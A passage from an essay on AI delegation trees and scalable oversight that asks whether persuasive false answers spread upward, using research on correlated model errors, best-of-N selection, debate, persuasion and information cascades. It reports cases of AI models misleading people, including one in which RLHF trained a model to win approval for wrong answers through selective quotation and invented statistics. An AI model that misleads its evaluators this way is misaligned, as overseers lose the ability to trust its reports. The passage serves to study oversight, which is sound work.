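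This protection requires the helpers to make independent mistakes. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model trade on the answers to true-or-false style questions. The correlation between copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. If ρ is this correlation, N copies are worth about

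N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are worth about 1.4, and so are a thousand. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from five to forty, while a single copy working alone scored 70%. The questions dealt with common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than usual.

Shared mistakes can greatly limit how much repeated majority votes reduce errors. Suppose helpers are wrong 20% of the time, but on 10% of questions they are all wrong together, and their other mistakes are independent. Three layers of voting reduce the error rate to 13.1%, 10.3%, and then 10.0%, where it stays because voting removes only the independent mistakes. The correlation between helpers' mistakes in this example is 0.44, well below what Begin and colleagues measured for copies of one model.

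Using different models helps only partly. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between model families, which makes ten models worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

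Shared errors weaken selection for false answers, because fewer merges receive both a true and a false answer. With an error correlation of 0.7, the growth factor at the first merge of pairs falls from 1.2 to 1.06. But this helps little on questions that tend to mislead every copy, because there may be no true answer to pick.

### Searching the leaves for the most convincing answer

So far, every false answer has had the same advantage, which is unrealistic. Suppose 1% of the bottom answers are ordinary false ones with w = 1.5, and 0.01% are more persuasive false ones with w = 5. When answers are merged in pairs, the ordinary kind grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer and the rare kind by about 1.67, so the rare kind becomes the more common of the two by around the fourteenth layer. In a deep tree, the few most persuasive false answers therefore matter more than the average one.

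In the extreme case, all readers agree on which answer is most convincing, and every merge passes that answer up. A tree with b answers per merge and d layers then returns the most convincing of its b^d bottom answers. This is the same procedure that AI researchers call best-of-N, in which a computer generates N answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

Whether this helps depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the question for AI training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In their model, an answer's score is

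U = V + X,

where V is its real value and X is an error. For a delegation tree, U is how convincing an answer is and X is the part of its appeal that it hasn't earned. They asked what happens to the average V of the answers that score above a threshold as the threshold rises.

If X is independent of V and has thin enough tails, the average V of the most convincing answer keeps rising as the tree grows, and it rises without limit if V has no upper limit. For example, if V and X are normally distributed and X's standard deviation is twice V's, readers respond mostly to noise, but the most convincing of nine answers is still on average about 0.7 standard deviations of V better than a typical answer. The most convincing of 1,024 is about 1.5 better, and the most convincing of a million is about 2.2 better.

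If X has heavy tails, much heavier than V's, the average V of the top scorers falls back to the average for all answers, so selecting them achieves nothing. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by two of the same researchers, explains why. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of results that are at least four standard deviations above average also reach five. Extreme values are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from fairly high values of both V and X. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from a single extreme value. If extreme values are more common for X than for V, the winner is an unusually persuasive answer of ordinary quality.

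Kwa and colleagues called this outcome catastrophic, and a reader objected that an answer no better than random isn't much of a catastrophe. It could still be catastrophic for the mayor, who would trust the answer because it had survived so many merges. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the worst answers' persuasiveness has the heaviest tails and selecting hard enough can produce an answer far below average.

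The number of layers affects how quickly a false answer gains ground. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that the selection pressure of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. In a tree, N is b^d, so the pressure grows in proportion to the number of layers, even though the number of answers grows exponentially. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of score distributions that includes some with heavy tails. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) recommend taking the top answer when the tails are light and choosing more cautiously when they are heavy.

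Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, AI models that score answers roughly as people would. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which is mildly encouraging. But their reassuring result also requires the error X to be independent of V, and they thought real errors probably aren't.

They gave an example of how much this matters. Suppose V follows a bell curve, and the error is large for answers of middling quality but zero for very good and very bad ones. Then the highest scores go to middling answers with lucky errors, and the average V of the winners falls back to zero, even though every tail is thin. Commenters on the earlier post raised a similar objection. One argued that a proposal full of extremely clever manipulation breaks the usual link between how good it seems and how good it is, and that the effect would look nothing like random noise.

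Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out a version for answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow another with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a small search helps and a large one does harm. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

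n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

answers. Suppose the means differ by 1, σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 1.3. Then n* is about 260, or eight layers of pairs. If σ_w is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000, or eighteen layers. A designer would have to know the spread of the scores very precisely to predict how deep a tree could safely go.

Yano and colleagues then used several reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of maths and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which makes a large search more likely to select a wrong answer. On some problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of answers grew. Picking the most convincing answer could therefore work in a test on a small tree and still fail in a deeper tree built the same way.

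## Whether the more persuasive answer is more often false

In the model above, false answers gain ground only if w, their persuasive advantage, is greater than 1. There don't seem to be any measurements of w from inside a delegation tree. But in many experiments, researchers have shown people or AI models a true answer and a false one and recorded which they accepted. If a judge has to choose between the two and is right with probability a, the false answer wins with probability 1−a, so

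w = (1−a)/a.

A judge who is right 75% of the time gives a w of about 0.33, one who is right 50% of the time gives 1, and one who is right 40% of the time gives 1.5. The values below are rough, because a single reader making a single choice in an experiment only approximates a merge.

### One adviser and no opponent

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes. The researchers told the adviser, usually an AI model, which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true.

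When an AI adviser and a participant disagreed, the adviser persuaded the participant 81% of the time if the adviser's answer was true and 71% of the time if it was false. The false answer therefore won 71% of the time when the participant started with the right answer, and 19% of the time when the participant started with the wrong one and the adviser argued for the truth. The average is 45%, so true answers had a small advantage, and w is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

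In one of the experiments, advisers who were other participants succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, which gives a w of about 0.52. For the AI advisers in the same experiment, w was about 0.74, though the difference may be due to chance.

The truth's advantage depended on how sure people were beforehand. It almost disappeared among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but was about 17 percentage points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to persuade. This is a problem for merges because the middle reader who receives the note about the spillway gates hasn't read the pages it came from and has no firm opinion to defend.

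He also can't question the person who wrote it. In another version of the experiment, the AI adviser stated an answer with no discussion. People switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32% of the time, so w was about 1.15.

The human advisers sometimes had to argue for an answer they had rejected themselves. They succeeded 26% of the time when arguing for a false answer they thought was false, and 43% of the time when arguing for a false answer they had chosen themselves. The sample was small, but honest mistakes seem to be harder to catch than lies. If all the helpers in a delegation tree are honest, any false answers they give will be honest mistakes.

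Experience helped people judge an AI adviser only when they found out whether it had been right. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people 61% of the time on the next question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. Someone who passes a note up a delegation tree rarely learns whether it was correct, so they have little chance to learn whose notes to distrust.

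### Answers chosen because they persuade

These figures describe typical arguments, but a deep tree selects unusually persuasive ones. Two groups of researchers have studied how deliberately making a model more persuasive affects accuracy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers also had the models' factual claims checked, more than 466,000 in all. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. But it also made the models' claims less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

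The pattern was strongest when the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion. The models then made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from an average of about one.

The evidence suggests that false claims don't make an answer more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they allowed for the total number of claims, false ones gave no extra advantage. Answers seem to persuade by making more claims, which also leads to more errors. A merge that favors detailed answers would therefore still pass more errors up the tree. But if this explanation is right, limiting the number of claims might remove much of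 the problem, whereas it would do little if the falsehoods themselves were persuasive.

One of their methods closely resembles a merge. For every reply, one model wrote at least 12 candidates and another picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. If 30% of the claims were inaccurate to begin with, which is roughly what the researchers found for one of the smaller models, the odds that a claim is inaccurate rise from 0.43 to 0.475. That makes w about 1.1, which is a weak effect. Even with very many answers per merge, it would take nearly fifty layers for false answers that start at 1% to become the majority.

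*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports a much larger effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers had a small model answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for each answer. Human evaluators then had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right.

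RLHF hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. In one setup, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. By the formula above, w rose from 0.75 to 1.41 in this setup, and from 0.69 to 0.93 in one that used more general ratings.

The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become lazy. The model had become better at quoting selectively, inventing plausible statistics and keeping a bad argument consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

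The model was very small by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones. But no one told it to deceive. Iterated amplification also trains a model on winning answers, so a small preference for convincing errors could likewise make the model better at producing them.

### When somebody argues back

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. In the debate version, two copies of an AI model that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In the other version, a single model argued for one answer, which was false half the time, and the judge could question the model. In both, a computer marked which quotations really came from the story.

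Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a lone adviser and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This is selection for persuasiveness, as in Wentworth's argument. It made AI judges less accurate when a single model advised them. It made them more accurate in debates, where an opponent replies, because the models improved more at arguing for true answers than for false ones.

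In the mayor's tree, people write competing answers but can't reply to each other. The person who wrote about seepage never sees the note about the gates, and she might not have a useful objection if she did, since she read different pages. Both of Khan's debaters had read the whole story and could use quotations to prove what was in it. When the researchers removed the quotations, accuracy fell. They expected that without checkable evidence, a debater could invent an account in which the wrong answer was right.

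Later experiments without a hidden text have found smaller benefits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used obscure scientific topics and recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken view. People chose the correct statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. A lone adviser made no real difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance.

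Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

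In the three successes, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic, summarising the objections as if they were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, especially since the successes also involved the most capable models.

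In these tests, one round of criticism produced almost all the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that replies helped more when a debate's verdicts are used to train a model. With a weak AI judge, letting the original model answer its critic made the results nearly as good as those from a stronger judge without the reply.

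### AI models at the merges

A model would be the reader in most merges in an AI delegation tree, so AI judges' weaknesses matter more here than people's. Some of these weaknesses have little to do with an argument's quality. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the same two arguments appeared in the opposite order.

Models that judge answers can be misled even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that mark answers to questions about images. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and added either an ordinary plausible explanation or a deliberate attempt at persuasion. On average, both shifted the judges' verdicts by about the same amount. An honest helper who clearly explains a mistaken answer could therefore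 mislead a judge as much as a manipulative one.

Letting the judge check the facts itself doesn't always solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges had to decide whether another agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, and failed the agent anyway. This is only one case, but it shows that a judge can check the facts correctly and still defer to someone else's opinion.

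Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate they had read. They told some judges to start from a correct view of the topic and others from a mistaken one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave way 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% when they were wrong. If both situations are equally common, minority judges end up with the false answer 54% of the time, and w is about 1.17. In panels of different models, minority judges gave way 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong, and w was about 0.71.

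This result is relevant to HCH, in which every node is the same person. It supports the suggestion that the nodes should be different people, but not conclusively, because the mistaken judges may have held more stubbornly to the view they had been given.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some questions have answers that people can verify just by thinking. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used this one: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

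The researchers gave this problem and a similar one to 226 students in 12 groups. In half of the groups, students could see their neighbours' answers but couldn't talk, and this didn't help. In the others, students could discuss the problem, and the right answer spread quickly, even in a group where only 2 of 14 students had it at first. Most of the students who switched to it had been very confident in the wrong answer. In one group, nobody had the right answer at first, and discussion didn't lead them to it.

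They then passed written arguments for the right answer along chains of people for eight generations, and the arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning. In a follow-up, 18 of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument wrote out a complete one, so people weren't just copying. Anyone who understands why the answer is yes can replace a missing step, so a correct proof can be an attractor of the kind Steiner described.

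However, the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments at each generation of the chains. In the follow-up, about half of the people who started with the wrong answer were convinced by a complete argument, and only a third could then write one themselves. Without this filter, many of the chains would have broken. Because the chains carried only correct arguments, they also don't show how a good argument would do against a convincing bad one.

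Mercier has used results like these to argue that people are much less gullible than many psychologists think. In his view, people have *epistemic vigilance*, meaning that they compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the reasons are good, and take account of who is speaking. Jones and colleagues' results partly support him, since people who were confidently right were the hardest to mislead. Some false answers were also very hard to defend. For one question, the AI adviser had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size on day five. The correct answer is day nine, and the adviser gave up in 54% of those conversations.

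But vigilance depends on knowing something about the question. People who knew little were about as easy to lead to the wrong answer as to the right one.

### What separates the results

The table converts the main results into values of w, using the formula at the start of this section.

| Who judged, and how | Right | w |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate with checked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 0.14 |
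| People, lone AI adviser with checked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 0.28 |
| AI models, debate with checked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 0.32 |
| People, lone human adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 66% | 0.52 |
| People, debate on obscure topics (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 0.74 |
| People, lone AI adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 55% | 0.82 |
| AI models, lone AI adviser with checked quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 54% | 0.85 |
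| People, AI trained on human approval (Wen and colleagues) | 42% | 1.41 |
| People, obscure topics before any debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 1.42 |

Most of the values are below 1, so the more persuasive answer is not, in general, more often false. If a typical merge worked like most of these experiments, a deeper tree would give better answers.

The exceptions are still worrying, because some merges resemble them more than they resemble the successes. An opponent's reply cut w from 0.28 to 0.14 for Khan's human judges and from 0.85 to 0.32 for the AI judges. Evidence that the judge could trust also made a large difference, as did enough prior knowledge to recognise a mistake. True answers did best on puzzles that a good argument can settle.

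The mayor's tree has none of these advantages. Her readers don't reply to one another's notes, the middle readers haven't seen the original pages, and no short proof shows which of a dam's weaknesses is the most serious. A value of w near 1, or somewhat above it, seems plausible for her tree. A tree of agents fixing a program might be much safer if the agent doing each merge can run the program and check whether it works.

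These values are also averages, which can hide questions where w is well above 1.

### What being convinced is worth

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes what it is like to be a judge whose w is close to 1. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic disasters, and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. Having an opponent argue back didn't help, because he didn't know enough ancient history to check either side.

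He concluded that if false arguments are as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced tells him nothing. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of being convinced if true / chance of being convinced if false).

If an adviser is equally likely to convince someone of a true answer and a false one, being convinced shouldn't change the odds that the answer is true. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers had an 81% chance of convincing someone of a true answer and a 71% chance for a false one. Someone who thought an answer was 50% likely to be true should have raised that to only 53% after an AI adviser convinced them. For a human adviser, whose chances were 65% for a true answer and 33% for a false one, the figure would be 66%.

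Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other cranks. Several were as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that most of them had to be wrong and that he couldn't tell which. A reader at a merge could use the same test. If three incompatible notes all seem compelling, the reader should put less trust in whichever one seems best.

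After that, Alexander decided to believe the archaeology professors. But a middle reader in the mayor's tree can ask only other readers who know as little as he does. He could go with the majority, but that helps only if they made up their minds separately.

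## Information cascades in theory and in the laboratory

Herding can lead a whole group to the same wrong answer even if everyone in it is honest and reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best to copy the people before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. In the same year, the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar result, which he called herd behaviour.

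### One reader after another

Suppose the mayor asks whether it is safe to leave the dam full this winter. Her readers each study their own pages, then take turns writing "safe" or "unsafe" on a shared sheet. Each can see the earlier answers but not the pages they were based on. At the start, both answers are equally likely to be true. Each reader's pages support the true answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's, and all the readers know this.

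Ann goes first. She has only her own pages, which suggest that the dam is unsafe, so she writes "unsafe".

Bob can work out from this what Ann's pages suggested. If his pages agree, he also writes "unsafe". If they disagree, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees "unsafe" twice. She knows what Ann's pages suggested, but Bob may have tossed a coin. Once Ann has written "unsafe", Bob does the same 85% of the time if the dam really is unsafe and 65% of the time if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the dam is unsafe are

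(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) ≈ 3.05,

or about 75%. If Carol's own pages suggest that the dam is safe, she divides these odds by 0.7/0.3, which leaves a probability of about 57%. "Unsafe" is still the better bet, so she writes it whatever her pages suggest.

The fourth reader, Dan, therefore learns nothing about Carol's pages from her answer. He is in the same position she was, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. If a hundred people write "unsafe", their answers contain no more information than the first two did.

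If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out, and Carol would have relied on her own pages, as Ann did. A cascade starts once one answer is two ahead. The outcome can depend entirely on the order of the evidence. If the first four readers' pages suggest unsafe, unsafe, safe and safe, everyone writes "unsafe", but if the order is reversed, everyone writes "safe".

Banerjee's model has a range of possible answers, as if the readers had to find the exact position of a leak. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains why people copy in that model too. Some people receive no clue, while others receive one that is either exactly right or worthless and can't tell which. Only an exact answer earns anything. An earlier person's choice might be exactly right, but a compromise close to it almost certainly isn't,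 so people copy the choice exactly.

### How often the line is wrong

Let p be the chance that one person's evidence is right. The first two people start a correct cascade if both have the right evidence, or if only the first does and the second's coin toss favours copying. This has probability p² + p(1−p)/2, which is 59.5% when p is 0.7. By the same reasoning, they start a wrong cascade 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they give different answers, and the next two people start afresh.

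In a long enough line, a cascade is certain to start eventually. The chance that it is wrong is therefore 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%. The general formula is

P(wrong cascade) = (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

Making the line longer doesn't help. The thousandth person is wrong about 25% of the time, only slightly less than the 30% if they decided alone. If people could also see all the earlier evidence, they would become almost certain of the truth. The majority of nine independent pieces of evidence is right 90% of the time, and of 25 pieces, 98% of the time.

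With weaker evidence, copying barely improves accuracy. If each person's evidence is right 51% of the time, the cascade is right 51.3% of the time, however many people join it.

Slightly better evidence at the front of the line can also make the group worse off. If Ann's pages are a little more reliable than everyone else's, Bob should defer to her instead of tossing a coin, and so should everyone after him, so the whole line relies on one set of pages. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

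Nothing in this model makes a false answer more appealing than a true one. Readers see only one word from each person, so nobody can sway them with a vivid or alarming note, and true answers start about three times as many cascades as false ones. Cascades support the claim that an honest group can settle on an error, but they are not evidence of selection. Selection also gets worse as a tree gets deeper, whereas adding people to a cascade doesn't change the error rate.

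### How a cascade breaks

Carol and everyone after her know that the cascade rests on the evidence of two people at most, so it is fragile. Suppose an inspector publishes a finding that the dam is safe, and the finding is exactly as reliable as one reader's pages. The probability that the dam is unsafe falls from 75% to 57%. For the next reader whose own pages suggest "safe", that probability falls to about 36%, so this reader should write "safe". Readers are then using their own evidence again, even if a thousand had copied before the inspector's finding.

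The first finding doesn't guarantee that the group will get the right answer, but repeated findings help a great deal. In an example from the 1992 paper, each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the thousandth person finds a correct cascade under way 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public finding per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

However, Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public information released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it may lead the first few to ignore their own evidence. Once a cascade has started, new public information can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal anything new.

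A little overconfidence can help too. If Bob trusts his own pages slightly too much, he never tosses a coin, so his answer shows which answer his pages supported. If everyone who faced a tie behaved like this, a wrong cascade could start only when two people in a row had wrong evidence. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, the share of wrong cascades would fall from 24.7% to 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%.

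### Drawing balls from an urn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used one urn with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another with one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought had been picked. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn. Participants heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier balls, and they earned money for guessing correctly.

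Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. Some of these cascades were wrong, as the theory predicts. Nobody in these groups tried to persuade the others or had anything to gain from misleading them.

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that gave people an incentive to agree with others' reports. They saw substantial cascades in that version as well. It resembles a team of AI agents whose training rewards them for matching the group's answer.

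*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and found that people copy others less than they should. A rational person would go against their own evidence whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but the average person did so only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. The odds that Carol's evidence was wrong were only 1.3 to 1, so the average person in her place would probably have written "safe". When following others was the better choice, people earned only 53% of what they could have, which Weizsäcker notes is little better than choosing at random.

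People who are stubborn in this way do worse themselves, but they give everyone later in the line another piece of evidence. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, tested much longer lines of people than Anderson and Holt had. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, and when the group switched answers, it usually switched to the right one. The researchers also found strong evidence that people gave their own information too much weight.

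According to the literature review in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a 2022 study found that people do this only when their own evidence conflicts with what others have done. Stubbornness can break a cascade in that situation, so the permanent error described in the original theory seems to require people who are more willing to defer than most people are.

### Language models in the same position

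This protection extends to AI only if models are stubborn in the same way. The closest test to the urn experiment is *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which gave nine language models a series of two-way choices. In one scenario, a model had to decide between appendicitis and another bowel condition. The prompt gave it one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, and stated how reliable each was.

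The researchers then estimated the weight the models gave each source, where 1 is ideal. The table converts these weights into the reliability the models in effect assigned to each source.

| Scenario | Stated reliability of every source | Model's own evidence, as weighted | Each adviser, as weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical diagnosis | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

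With weak evidence, the models relied on advisers more than on themselves. When one adviser contradicted a model's own equally reliable evidence, the model kept to its own evidence 40% of the time in the legal scenario and 61% in the investment scenario. A line of models behaving as they did in the legal scenario would tend to start copying after a single answer, which is sooner than they should according to the theory.

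The differences in the table are small, and each level of reliability used a different story, so something about legal cases may have caused the effect. The advisers were also part of the prompt, and no model's answer influenced any other answer, so the experiment can't show how long a cascade would last.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found much less copying. They had four language models repeat a trading experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see the earlier trades. The models followed their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their hints, they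 traded against the crowd.

By this measure, the models followed earlier trades less often than people did, sometimes even when following them would have been more profitable. But prices in the experiment rose and fell with earlier trades, so anyone who copied late got a worse deal. Readers who copy an answer from a shared sheet face no such penalty. The models' performance was also rather fragile. When the researchers used red for good news about the asset and green for bad news, very few of the models' decisions were rational.

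The largest experiment suggests the opposite. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. For each of 13 models, thousands of copies with different made-up backgrounds took turns to look at 48 song titles, pick four, read their lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some copies could not see the others' choices. The rest were split into groups of 720 and could see how many recommendations each song had received so far in their group, starting from zero.

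Two random halves of the population recommended almost exactly the same songs when the copies couldn't see the counts, but different groups of the same model ended up with different favourites when they could. For all 13 models, when the list also put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to copies working alone did.

In the original study with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. The models did not reliably correct themselves in this way. More capable models herded less, but they didn't reliably recover when they did. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, whereas the models only read the lyrics. The experiment shows that early choices can sway a large group of models. It doesn't show that the group becomes less accurate, because there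 was no right answer.

The trading and song experiments may disagree because the traders had a clear hint of their own, while the copies choosing songs started with only a list of titles. When Hashemi and colleagues let each copy assess twelve songs instead of four, herding weakened but didn't disappear. If this explanation is right, models will herd most on questions where their own evidence is weak, which are also the questions where a group most needs to combine what its members know.

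Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, proved that language-model agents following a certain Bayesian procedure start to herd after a finite number of steps and then ignore what they observe. The older herding result therefore holds for models that follow this procedure, but the proof does not show that models would herd without it.

### Hiding the other readers' answers

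In a delegation tree, the simplest protection is to keep siblings, the helpers who report to the same node, from seeing one another's answers. If the mayor's nine readers write "safe" or "unsafe" on a shared sheet, the majority is right about 75% of the time, compared with 90% if they answer separately and the mayor counts the votes. The readers, pages and amount of work are the same in both cases.

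The 1992 paper suggests something similar for society at large, where it might be better to hide the first several people's choices until later. Those people would then have to live with choices they made without help. A tree mostly avoids this problem, because only the answer at the top matters. The mayor still gets the right answer if three of her nine readers are wrong and the other six outvote them.

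But siblings can easily lose their independence by accident. A designer might give all the agents a shared memory to save them from repeating work, and the first conclusion written there then influences the others as Ann's did. Agents might also send drafts to their siblings for comment. In both cases, the merge may receive nine matching answers without any sign that seven of them are copies.

Reports that contain only conclusions make this worse. If Carol writes only "unsafe", what she found in her pages is lost. If she writes "unsafe, because of the first two answers, although my own pages suggest the dam is safe", she may still be wrong, but Dan can count her evidence. Once enough evidence builds up against the first two readers' answer, somebody will change it. Sharing information between siblings is therefore much less dangerous when they include what they found as well as what they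 concluded.

Asking for a precise probability instead of a verdict can also help. In the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades generally don't occur when people can adjust their answers by any amount, because even a small piece of private evidence then shifts the answer, and the next person can see the shift. Adding a third option may not be enough. In one of the survey's examples, people choose 0, ½ or 1, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the first person does best to choose ½ whatever their evidence is. Their answer reveals nothing about that evidence, so everyone after them is in the same position and also chooses ½.

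Hiding answers does not prevent mistakes that all the readers would have made anyway. Copies of one AI model share many such mistakes, so the 90% figure is a best case for them.

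## Rumours that outran the truth and rumours that did not

Good wording could not help an answer win in the cascade experiments, but rumours compete more openly. People scrolling through a social network see dozens of messages and repeat a few, and the most repeated messages reach the most new readers. This is the clearest human case of messages competing to be retold, and researchers have records of millions of people's choices about what to repeat.

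### True and false stories on Twitter

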